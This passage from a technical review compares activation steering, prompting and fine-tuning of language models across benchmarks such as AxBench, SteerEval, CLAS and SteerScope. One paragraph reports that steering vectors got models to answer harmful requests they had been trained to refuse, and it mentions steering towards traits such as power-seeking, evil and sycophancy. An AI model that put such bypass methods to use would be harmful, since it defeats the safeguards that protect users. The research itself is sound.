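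So far this is algebra and needs no experiment. Xu and colleagues also claim that the three methods respond alike as their strength increases, and for this they define two quantities. Preference is the model's leaning towards a concept. Utility is its ability to write a coherent answer that does the task, whichever way it leans. For each question they take two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and assume that the probability of each splits into two factors:

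P(favourable review) = P(valid answer) × P(favourable)

P(unfavourable review) = P(valid answer) × P(unfavourable)

The last factors in the two lines add up to 1. Dividing one line by the other removes P(valid answer), and adding the lines leaves nothing else. Writing U for the sum of the two reviews' probabilities gives

preference = log [P(favourable review) / P(unfavourable review)]

utility = log [U / (1 − U)]

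Suppose an unsteered model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.06 and the unfavourable one 0.02. Preference is log 3, or 1.10, and utility is log (0.08/0.92), or −2.44. After steering, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.001. Preference has risen to log 30, or 3.40, while utility has fallen to log (0.031/0.969), or −3.44. The favourable review is now thirty times as likely as the unfavourable one, up from three times, but the model is less likely to write either.

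Both formulas follow from the assumption that preference and utility are independent. They also count every answer except the two chosen ones as a failure. A steered model that switched to a third, equally good review would lose utility by this measure.

Xu and colleagues then varied the strength of each method on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, intervening at one layer of each. Their data covered psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the benchmark AxBench. All three methods gave curves of similar shape. Preference rose in roughly a straight line at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell on both sides. Trained changes therefore reduce competence when scaled up, as hand-made vectors do. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids much of this risk because developers normally use the change at the strength they trained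 it at.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues suppose that the activations a model handles well lie in or near a thin region of activation space, which they call a manifold. The farther steering moves an activation from this region, the less reliably later layers can use it. They represent the loss by a factor D(m), which lies between 0 and 1:

preference = (slope × m + start) × D(m) + offset

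utility = start × D(m) + offset

The start and offset differ between the two lines. Utility has no slope because of the assumption that a steering vector has almost no component along the direction for utility.

The team chose a convenient smooth curve for D rather than deriving its shape. The curve has three constants for positive strengths and three for negative ones, bringing the total for each preference curve to nine. Most of the fits account for more than 95% of the variation, so the formula describes the data well. But a formula with nine adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves of this kind, so the fits are weak evidence for the manifold. The team also refitted the constants on the test examples instead of using the earlier fits to predict them.

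### Free numbers and few examples

The numbers behind Panickssery's point about degrees of freedom vary by model. In Gemma-2-9B, each activation vector has 3,584 entries, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the inner width of the MLP layers as 14,336. The Gemma Team lists twice that width, apparently because it counts two parallel halves together. The matrix that carries an MLP layer's result back to the residual stream therefore has 14,336 × 3,584 entries.

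| What changes | Free numbers | Compared with one vector |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 3,584 | 1 |
| A rank-1 LoRA on that matrix | 14,336 + 3,584 = 17,920 | 5 times |
| Every entry of that matrix | 51,380,224 | 14,336 times |
| Every weight in the model | 9,242,164,736 | about 2.6 million times |

The steering strength adds nothing to the first row. Bao and colleagues train the strength and the direction as separate parameters, but only their product affects the model.

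Having fewer free numbers lowers the risk of fitting noise, but a restriction that is wrong introduces an error that more examples cannot remove.

A toy calculation shows both effects. Suppose the ideal push towards brevity is 4 units for mathematics questions and 2 units for history questions. There are n examples, half from each subject, and each gives a noisy reading of its subject's ideal push, with a variance of 16. One method, like a steering vector, estimates a single push for both subjects, while the other estimates a separate push for each.

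The single push is the average of all n readings. It centres on 3, which is wrong by 1 unit for both subjects, and noise adds 16/n to the expected squared error:

error of the single push = 1² + 16/n

Each of the separate pushes centres on the right value but uses only half the readings:

error of the separate pushes = 16/(n/2) = 32/n

| Examples, n | Single push | Separate pushes |
|---|---|---|
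| 4 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

The restricted method has the lower error with 4 examples, the two methods are equal at 16, and beyond that the flexible method is better by a growing margin. The number of examples at which they are equal rises with the number of quantities to estimate. With 100 subjects and the same average mismatch, the separate pushes would have an error of 1,600/n and would need more than 1,584 examples to beat the single push. If every subject needed the same push, there would be no mismatch and the single push would have the lower error at any n.

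This matches the pattern Sutton describes, but it also shows two exceptions. The assumption may be true, or the developer may have no way to get more examples, as with a rare fault for which they have only 50.

The danger for fine-tuning is smaller than the raw parameter counts suggest. Training starts from a model that already works and usually changes it only a little, so it does not need 2.6 million times as much data as a steering vector. But extra parameters can still do harm. In two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a LoRA on every layer learned almost nothing that carried over to the test, while a LoRA on a single layer did much better, probably because it overfitted less. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering did better than LoRA on small sets of contrasting examples. In some cases, vectors trained by reinforcement learning also beat full fine-tuning, which *Steering LLM Reasoning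 Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) attributes to the vectors' small number of parameters.

### Finding the vector

The algebra shows that a good vector would act on the model as a trained bias does, but it doesn't show how to find one. In Xu and colleagues' test of psychopathic traits, Gemma-2-9B-IT scored 50% without steering, 53% with a difference-in-means vector, and 97% with a vector found by ordinary supervised training and added at the same layer. Both vectors have 3,584 numbers and enter the model in the same way, so the difference in scores comes entirely from how the numbers were chosen. The test had only 100 questions, but Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave a similar result, 55% against 97%. The difference-in-means vector did better on power-seeking, where it raised Gemma's score from 1.87 to 2.95 out of 4, compared with 3.30 for the trained vector. SPLIT, the practical method that Xu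 and colleagues derive from their analysis, is itself a training objective.

Trained vectors may also differ greatly from the ones a person would design. Wang and colleagues taught a model that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for a real city. The obvious vector, the activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename, worked well in early layers. But for such tasks, training usually produced vectors that pointed in very different directions from the obvious ones. Vectors trained from different random starts also differed noticeably from each other. Evidently several vectors can have the same effect, which may make a usable one easier to find but makes it harder to interpret any one of them.

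### What one vector can express

Adding the same vector to a model's activations can affect different inputs differently, because later layers are not linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, z − 5) and the vector raises z by 2. If z goes from 2 to 4, the output stays at 0, but if z goes from 4 to 6, the output rises from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. They trained a vector to make a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

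Other changes are out of reach. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that small changes to activations and small changes to weights have closely related effects on a layer, and then give a case that separates them. A block outputs x + F(x), its input plus what it computes from that input. In their example F(x) = max(0, x), so inputs of −2 and 2 give outputs of −2 and 4. Suppose a developer wants −1 and 4:

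- Adding a constant of 1 corrects the first output but turns the second into 5.
- Changing the weight on F(x) cannot affect the first output, because F(−2) is 0.
- Halving the whole output, which is an input-dependent kind of steering that Adila and colleagues study, gives −1 and 2.
- Tripling F(x) and then halving the whole output gives −1 and 4.

In this example, the weight change and the steering each do something the other cannot. But a full network has many layers, so fine-tuning could achieve the steering's effect by changing weights elsewhere. Adila and colleagues also caution that their link between the two methods holds only for small changes.

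To test the limits of constants, they also trained one vector per layer and nothing else. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.7% with these vectors and 91.6% with full fine-tuning. On ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists of operations, Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with the vectors and 77.1% with full fine-tuning.

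## Benchmark comparisons of steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is a large comparison of the kind that Orgad and colleagues call for. It tests prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on the same concepts with the same marking scheme. Prompting scored highest, and most of the steering methods scored far lower. The mostly Stanford team had some reason to hope that steering would win, because it included Potts, who defends interpretability research against the bitter lesson.

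### How AxBench scores a method

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Wu and colleagues took the descriptions from automatically generated labels for the features of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B.

Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 of them, working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The other 72 were Gemma's own answers to instructions, with no concept added. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the full set for one concept cost less than a cent.

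Each method then had to get the concept into Gemma's answers to ten new instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote a short prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, which the team put before the instruction. The fine-tuning methods trained on the 72 responses containing the concept. The steering methods added a vector at one layer. The team tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions, picked the best one for each concept, and scored it on the other half.

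GPT-4o-mini also did the marking. It gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, for how closely it related to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any mark is zero, the score is zero.

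*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study, includes two outputs that show the effect of AxBench's scoring. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "bonsoir", then warned the user to drink responsibly. This got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. With a feature for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. A method therefore can't do well on AxBench by steering so strongly that the model no longer addresses the question. However, wrong answers can still score well if they are on topic, because the score doesn't measure correctness.

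### Prompting first, SAEs far behind

The table gives average scores out of 2, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test of whether a method can detect a concept in a text. That column shows the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Both models | Detection |
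|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.093 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

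Prompting is the only method here that does much better on the larger model. The bitter lesson would be a reason to prefer such a method, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Wu and colleagues list LoReFT with the fine-tuning baselines, but it learns a low-rank change to the activations without changing the weights. It beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which complicates the usual summary that fine-tuning came second. The large gap in the table is between ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, and it has more to do with how a method finds its change than with whether the change is to weights or activations.

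ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, and it uses a single direction w, as a steering vector does. During training, it computes a detection score for the concept at each token by taking the dot product of w with the activation and setting negative results to zero. It then averages the few largest scores, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to the activation at every token. Optimisation adjusts w to make the responses containing the concept more probable, and penalises detection scores outside the top few. The same direction therefore has to both detect the concept and produce it. With the same 144 examples, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means.

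Training a direction was not enough to make it steer well. The linear probe is also trained on labelled examples, and it detects concepts about as well as anything in the table, yet it is almost useless for steering. It was trained to tell texts apart, and later layers may not respond to a direction that separates two sets of activations. More surprisingly, a plain vector trained only to make the concept-bearing responses more probable scored 0.026, the lowest of all. The trained vector for psychopathic traits described earlier worked very well, so the details of training and scaling seem to matter a great deal, which is a reason for caution about any single method's place in the ranking.

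The detection scores are also high partly because much of the test is easy. A classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, slightly below difference-in-means. Word counting works well because language models wrote the texts, and their texts about a bridge tend to contain the word "bridge".

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for SAE features tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor result. If a feature's label is wrong, the SAE method still steers with that feature but is scored against the label. Prompting and fine-tuning start from the label itself, so a wrong label doesn't lower their scores. The team tried to correct for this by using the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. Detection rose from 0.695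 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Broad intentions and exact words

SAE labels are a haphazard list of targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SteerEval, which arranges targets by how specific they are. Level 1 is a general intention, such as showing autonomy or enthusiasm. Level 2 specifies the manner, such as showing autonomy by having the model present its decisions as its own. Level 3 requires particular words, such as "self-authored" or "hooray". SteerEval has 72 concepts, each with 70 training examples, divided into eight per level in each of three areas (personality, sentiment and language features).

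The team rewrote the questions to avoid hinting at the concept, and kept the two answers in each training pair nearly the same except for the concept. GPT-4.1-mini scored the outputs from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as AxBench. The figures below are averages of the published Gemma-2-9B scores over the three areas.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
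| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For general intentions (level 1), a simple average of activations did as well as a prompt on Gemma. Results were similar for the other two models in the study, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a bare prompt, but a prompt with three examples clearly outperformed either vector, even at level 1. At level 3, difference-in-means did not make Gemma any more likely to use the required word.

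Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting dominates AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. Difference-in-means may fail partly because it adds the same vector at every token, whereas a word like "hooray" belongs in one or two places. But RePS also adds a vector, and it scored about half of the available marks, so some of the failure comes from how difference-in-means finds its direction. The average difference between texts with and without a particular word may be too weak to use, while training can keep adjusting a vector until the word appears.

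The level 3 result may matter little to developers, who can put a word like "hooray" in the prompt instead of using a steering vector to elicit it. A vector might be useful at level 1, but its best result there on Gemma only equaled that of a prompt that needed no training examples. SteerEval has no fine-tuning baseline, so it doesn't show whether LoRA would have kept up at level 3. It also tests one concept at a time in a single exchange, while real products often combine several instructions over a long conversation.

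### Letting training choose the strength

AxBench and SteerEval both search for one good steering strength per concept and then use it for every input. In April 2026, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the hand-designed direction but let training decide the strength. Their method, CLAS, changes an activation h to

h′ = h + (c·h + k)d

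The direction d comes from a probe trained on prompts with and without the concept. The vector c and the number k are learned separately for each layer to make the wanted completions more probable. The strength changes from token to token, as in the method of Heyman and Vandeputte, but here it can also be negative.

The comparison covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation, writing C++ when the prompt does not ask for it, and turning film reviews positive. The prompts never described the task. LoRA and ReFT (a relative of LoReFT) learned from ten example completions, and every method could make only a rank-1 change at each layer. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over ten of the tasks.

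| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| Same direction, fixed strength | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

A steering method beat LoRA on three of the four models. We would expect this with so few examples, for the reasons given in the section on the mathematics. CLAS starts with a direction and only has to learn when to apply it, while LoRA must learn both from ten completions. Hsu and colleagues claim the advantage only when labelled data is limited.

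The methods did not have equal data, because on most tasks the probe behind CLAS used 200 labelled prompts that LoRA and ReFT did not. Hsu and colleagues rightly point out that a yes-or-no label costs much less than a written completion, but a developer who can label 200 prompts could perhaps write a few more completions instead. Each task also had only 50 test prompts, so one answer changes its accuracy by two percentage points.

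The fixed strengths worked well enough for tone. On positive film reviews, the fixed strength scored 86% and the learned one 87.5%, and on pompous vocabulary the fixed strength was ahead. On step-by-step reasoning, however, the fixed strength scored only 42%, compared with 76% for the learned one. Learning the strength was also much quicker than searching for it. On the 70-billion-parameter model, learning took an average of 218 seconds per task and searching took 10,604, because the search has to generate and mark whole answers at every candidate strength. Here, replacing a person's trial and error with optimisation saved time and improved the result, much as Sutton would expect.

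Hsu and colleagues then tested how much the hand-designed part contributed by swapping the concept direction for a random one. Random directions hardly worked with a fixed strength, but with a learned strength they reached 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, better than the 65% the concept direction achieved with a fixed strength. On the other three models, the concept direction with a fixed strength stayed ahead of the random ones. When both had learned strengths, random directions also came close to the concept direction on six of the 11 tasks. The concept direction still helped, by 14 percentage points on Qwen and more on the larger Llama models. But a good part of what looks like steering towards a concept is the learned part of the method adjusting to produce the wanted completions along whatever direction it is given.

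The steering direction also worked as a detector for the concept, averaging 96% accuracy across the layers of Qwen, compared with 71% for the direction LoRA had learned and 66% for a random one. A developer who uses CLAS therefore gets a monitor along with the steering. This is convenient but isn't a strong reason to steer, because a developer who prefers LoRA can train the same probe and run it alongside.

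### Choosing SAE features with labelled data

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that SAEs, which ranked lowest of the well-known methods in AxBench, had done badly because of poor labels. They built a way of labelling features using human data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of each post's words on which the feature was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

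Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features gave overall scores on several forums that were about level with the LoRA score published in AxBench, but prompting remained better. The procedure was developed on layer 32 with seven of the eleven forums, then applied unchanged to layer 17 and the other four forums, with broadly similar results. An attempt with Llama-3.1-8B and a different set of SAEs failed.

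Better labels clearly account for some of the gain, because when a label is correct, the method gets credit for what the feature does. On the score for including the concept, the new features came close to prompting, whereas features with the old automatic labels were far below it.

Another part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen used the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical automatic label. They did not run LoRA on the new concepts, so "close to LoRA" refers to its score on AxBench's harder list. LoRA might well have scored higher on the new concepts too.

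Selection also improved steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen put the old automatic labels back on the features their procedure had chosen, those features still steered better than random ones. So the procedure finds features that are easier to steer with, regardless of their labels. AxBench had also used labelled examples to pick features, without improving steering, but it was looking for the best feature for a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen started from 131,000 features and hundreds of tags and kept the pairs that matched best. They show that an SAE contains some features that steer well. But a developer usually wants a particular behaviour, and the SAE may have no good feature for it, whereas LoRA needs only examples of that behaviour.

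Another possible reason they give for the gain is that they chose the strength separately for each feature, while AxBench used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable for someone studying what a feature does, but that training is why prompting is attractive to someone choosing a way to control a model. It has already been done, and every new concept can use it without further training. They seem to accept this, since they call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and recommend SAEs for research more than for production.

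### Counting the side effects

By October 2026, when Yang, Jiang and colleagues published *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. That score includes only two kinds of harm, irrelevance and loss of fluency, so the paper examines what else the methods damage. Its benchmark, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on 15 measures. It reuses AxBench's 500 concepts and its two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 new examples per concept written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

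Of the fifteen measures, one is how clearly the model expresses the concept. Eleven cover side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, elementary mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

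Yang and colleagues divide each of the eleven losses by the full range of its measure and average the results. For example, a drop in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on its two-point scale is a loss of 0.10, and a drop in accuracy on a knowledge test from 70% to 64% is a loss of 0.06, so the average of these two is 0.08. They compute this average at every strength of every method, which gives a curve of side effects against success.

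No steering method on either model expressed the concept more clearly than the prompting baseline without causing more side effects. The best-known competitor to prompting was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on every layer and is trained to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. At its chosen strength, it raised expression of the concept by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

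No method beat prompting on both counts at once, but prompting was not better in every way. A-PSR can express the concept more strongly than the prompt does, and a developer who needs very strong expression might accept the tradeoff. Developers can also increase the strength of steering gradually, while the prompting baseline has only one setting.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the conclusion depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of draws on one model and 92% on the other. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has some chance of finding a steering method that beats prompting.

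Methods that learn from feedback generally had a better balance than those that compute a direction from averages or take it from an SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training checks the effect on the model's output, while computing a difference of means does not constrain the vector's other effects. A few weak interventions improved unrelated abilities. Adding certain vectors at low strength raised scores on the general-knowledge test, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the directions overlap with something useful and that the gain is not just an effect of disturbing the model slightly.

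SteerScope also measured how more training data affects the methods. The table gives the improvement in AxBench's overall score over an unmodified model after training on 24 or 144 examples per concept.

| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
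| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The figures for 24 and 144 examples come from slightly different tests, and those for full fine-tuning cover only 13 to 20 concepts instead of 50. Prompting uses no training examples, so the small changes in its row give a rough idea of how much the difference between the tests affects the scores.

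On the larger model, LoRA did worse than difference-in-means with 24 examples but was twice as good with 144. The toy calculation of bias and noise predicts this crossover, which comes early, at a number of examples that costs a few cents. On the smaller model, LoRA was already far ahead with 24 examples, so the point at which training overtakes a simple average differs between models.

Difference-in-means reaches a large share of its final performance with very few examples. So does HyperSteer, a separate network that learns from many concepts how to produce vectors for new ones. Yang and colleagues call this sample efficiency, but it is only a modest advantage for difference-in-means, because its final performance is low. A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 need more examples to approach their best results, but A-PSR and LoRA end up performing much better than difference-in-means.

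LoRA and full fine-tuning did not beat prompting here either. With 144 examples on the larger model, LoRA's answers expressed the concept less clearly than the prompted ones and lost more relevance to the question. On the smaller model they expressed the concept more clearly, but their loss of relevance was nearly three times that of the prompted answers. A-PSR and LoReFT, which act on activations, scored above LoRA and full fine-tuning on both models. With this little data, prompting was the strongest competitor to steering, ahead of the direct training that Panickssery proposed, unless one counts A-PSR, whose gains came with larger trade-offs.

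Writing a good prompt also takes little skill, especially with the larger model. One of SteerScope's baselines inserts the name of the concept into the same fixed sentence every time. On the smaller model, this raised the score by 0.60, compared with 0.84 for a prompt written specially for each concept. On the larger model, the fixed sentence raised it by 0.98, almost as much as the special prompt's 1.03.

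Prompting also carried over best to other languages on the smaller model, where it kept all of its improvement when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. LoRA kept 92% and difference-in-means 46%. The gaps were narrower on the larger model, where prompting kept 95%, LoRA 94% and difference-in-means 88%. The steered models usually kept expressing the concept in the new language, but more often strayed from the question.

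A language model again scored the outputs for concept, relevance and fluency, using AxBench's instructions. When Wu and colleagues had five people score 30 outputs each, the correlation between people was 0.57 and that between people and the model was 0.58. The automatic judge is thus about as good as another person, although people agree only moderately on these scores. It also makes some odd mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave no credit for the concept "cavalry" to an output that had started explaining that a horse was ready to eat. Such errors add noise to every method's score but are unlikely to explain the large gaps in these benchmarks.

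### Targets that fit in a prompt

AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope all define their targets by a description in words, which can always be used in a prompt. To make training examples, the teams gave the description to a language model and asked it for answers that fit. They then trained LoRA and the steering vectors on those answers. Every target is therefore something that one model already does when asked, and the trained methods learn it from that model's answers instead of from the description.

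Prompting ought to do well in such a comparison, and its success doesn't answer Panickssery's defence of steering, which concerned changes that nobody knows how to put into words or training data. None of these benchmarks is designed to include such a change. The nearest case is a task that Hsu and colleagues left out of their comparison with LoRA and ReFT. The task was to get models to answer harmful requests they had learned to refuse, where simply asking is supposed to fail. Steering succeeded, but LoRA and ReFT did not with ten examples. This is only one task, and people have found many prompts that get past refusals, so the result doesn't show that steering was necessary. A proper test of Panickssery's idea would define success by a measured result, such as accuracy on hard problems, and give no method a description of how to achieve it.

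The benchmarks also don't measure whether a concept survives when a user asks the model to drop it. Wu and colleagues mention that users can talk a model out of its prompted instructions, and name this as one reason for interest in steering. A user can't talk a model out of a steering vector in the same way, but the instructions in these tests are ordinary requests, so the scores above don't capture this difference.

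Most of the models date from 2024 and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because public SAEs existed for it, and later studies kept it so their results would be comparable. Only Hsu and colleagues tested models as large as 70 billion parameters. Newer models follow instructions better, which probably makes the prompting baseline harder to beat, but their internal concepts may also be cleaner and easier to steer with.

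The amounts of training data are also small. A limit of 144 examples per concept favors steering and makes it hard to tell how well fine-tuning would perform with more. SteerScope's increase from 24 to 144 examples is only a small part of the growth that Sutton's forecast is about, and the trained methods gained much more from it than the difference of means did.

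## Experiments in which the intervention is learned

In SteerScope, the steering methods that gained most from extra examples were those that trained their vectors. Other experiments rely even more on optimisation. In some, nobody chooses a layer or writes contrasting examples, and in one, AI agents devise the whole intervention. Most of these methods still change activations, so they help to show whether the bitter lesson counts against steering itself or only against designing it by hand.

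### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* describes vectors trained using only rewards. The team added one vector, initially zero, at the end of every layer and left the model's own weights unchanged. The model tried each mathematics problem many times, and a program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it ended with the correct answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise.

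Training subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward for each attempt. If one attempt in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Optimisation then shifts all the vectors slightly to make the correct attempt more probable and the others less probable. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. This is presumably why the team used 64 or 128 attempts per problem for the two models that almost never succeeded at first, and only 16 for the other two.

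People chose the problems, the reward rule and the training settings, but they did not write examples of good reasoning, pick a layer or search for a steering strength. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on each benchmark's own training problems. MATH is a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. The LoRA had rank 4.

| Test and method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
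|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K, vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K, LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K, full fine-tuning | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| MATH, untrained | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH, vectors | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
| MATH, LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| MATH, full fine-tuning | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

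The vectors produced most of the improvement that full fine-tuning did. Some of the largest gains probably come from learning to put the answer in a box, since an untrained model that solves a problem but writes the answer elsewhere gets no credit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, started at 66% on GSM8K and had much less room to improve.

The team also trained on each benchmark and tested on the other, which makes 16 comparisons. The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five and tied in one. LoRA beat the vectors in 13, usually by a few points. The team writes that LoRA always closes the gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning, but with Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA stayed 2 to 3 points behind full fine-tuning on both tests in the table. A fixed vector per layer therefore did surprisingly well here, though slightly worse than a change that depends on the input.

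To interpret the trained vectors, the team looked at which output tokens each one pushed the model towards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were programming terms and the names of people and places for the vector at layer 2, words about correctness at layer 17, and connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. Someone designing a vector for arithmetic might have thought of the connecting words, but probably wouldn't have started with programming terms. These readings are rough, since later layers can change the effect of an early vector.

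The team takes the results as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. This assumes that adding a vector can only amplify existing features, which the experiment doesn't test. If the assumption is right, the results support Panickssery's claim that useful changes often correspond to something the model has already learned. But the team found the change by optimisation, using the same problems and rewards as full fine-tuning. A developer who used this method would train directly for the final behaviour, as she suggested, but store the result as vectors.

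### Copying the effect of a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte start from a prompt that works and train a vector to have the same effect. They use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one includes an instruction, such as to flatter the user. The model answers the prompt that includes the instruction. Automatic judges score each answer for the instructed trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail.

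They then run the same answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. Because the answer is the same in both runs, subtracting the second run's activations from the first's gives the instruction's effect at every token. They train a vector, and the gate max(0, w·h + k) that scales it at each token, so that adding the scaled vector in the second run reproduces the first run's activations as closely as possible.

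The gate matters when an instruction affects tokens unequally. Suppose the instruction moves the activation by 6 units at one token and by 0 at the next two. The best constant push is the average, 2 units, which leaves a total squared error of 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. A gated intervention that adds a 6-unit push only at the first token can bring the error to zero.

For personality traits, an automated pipeline writes the questions and the instructions, so a person supplies little more than the trait. The table shows how strongly answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers set each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

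| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with gate, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with gates, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

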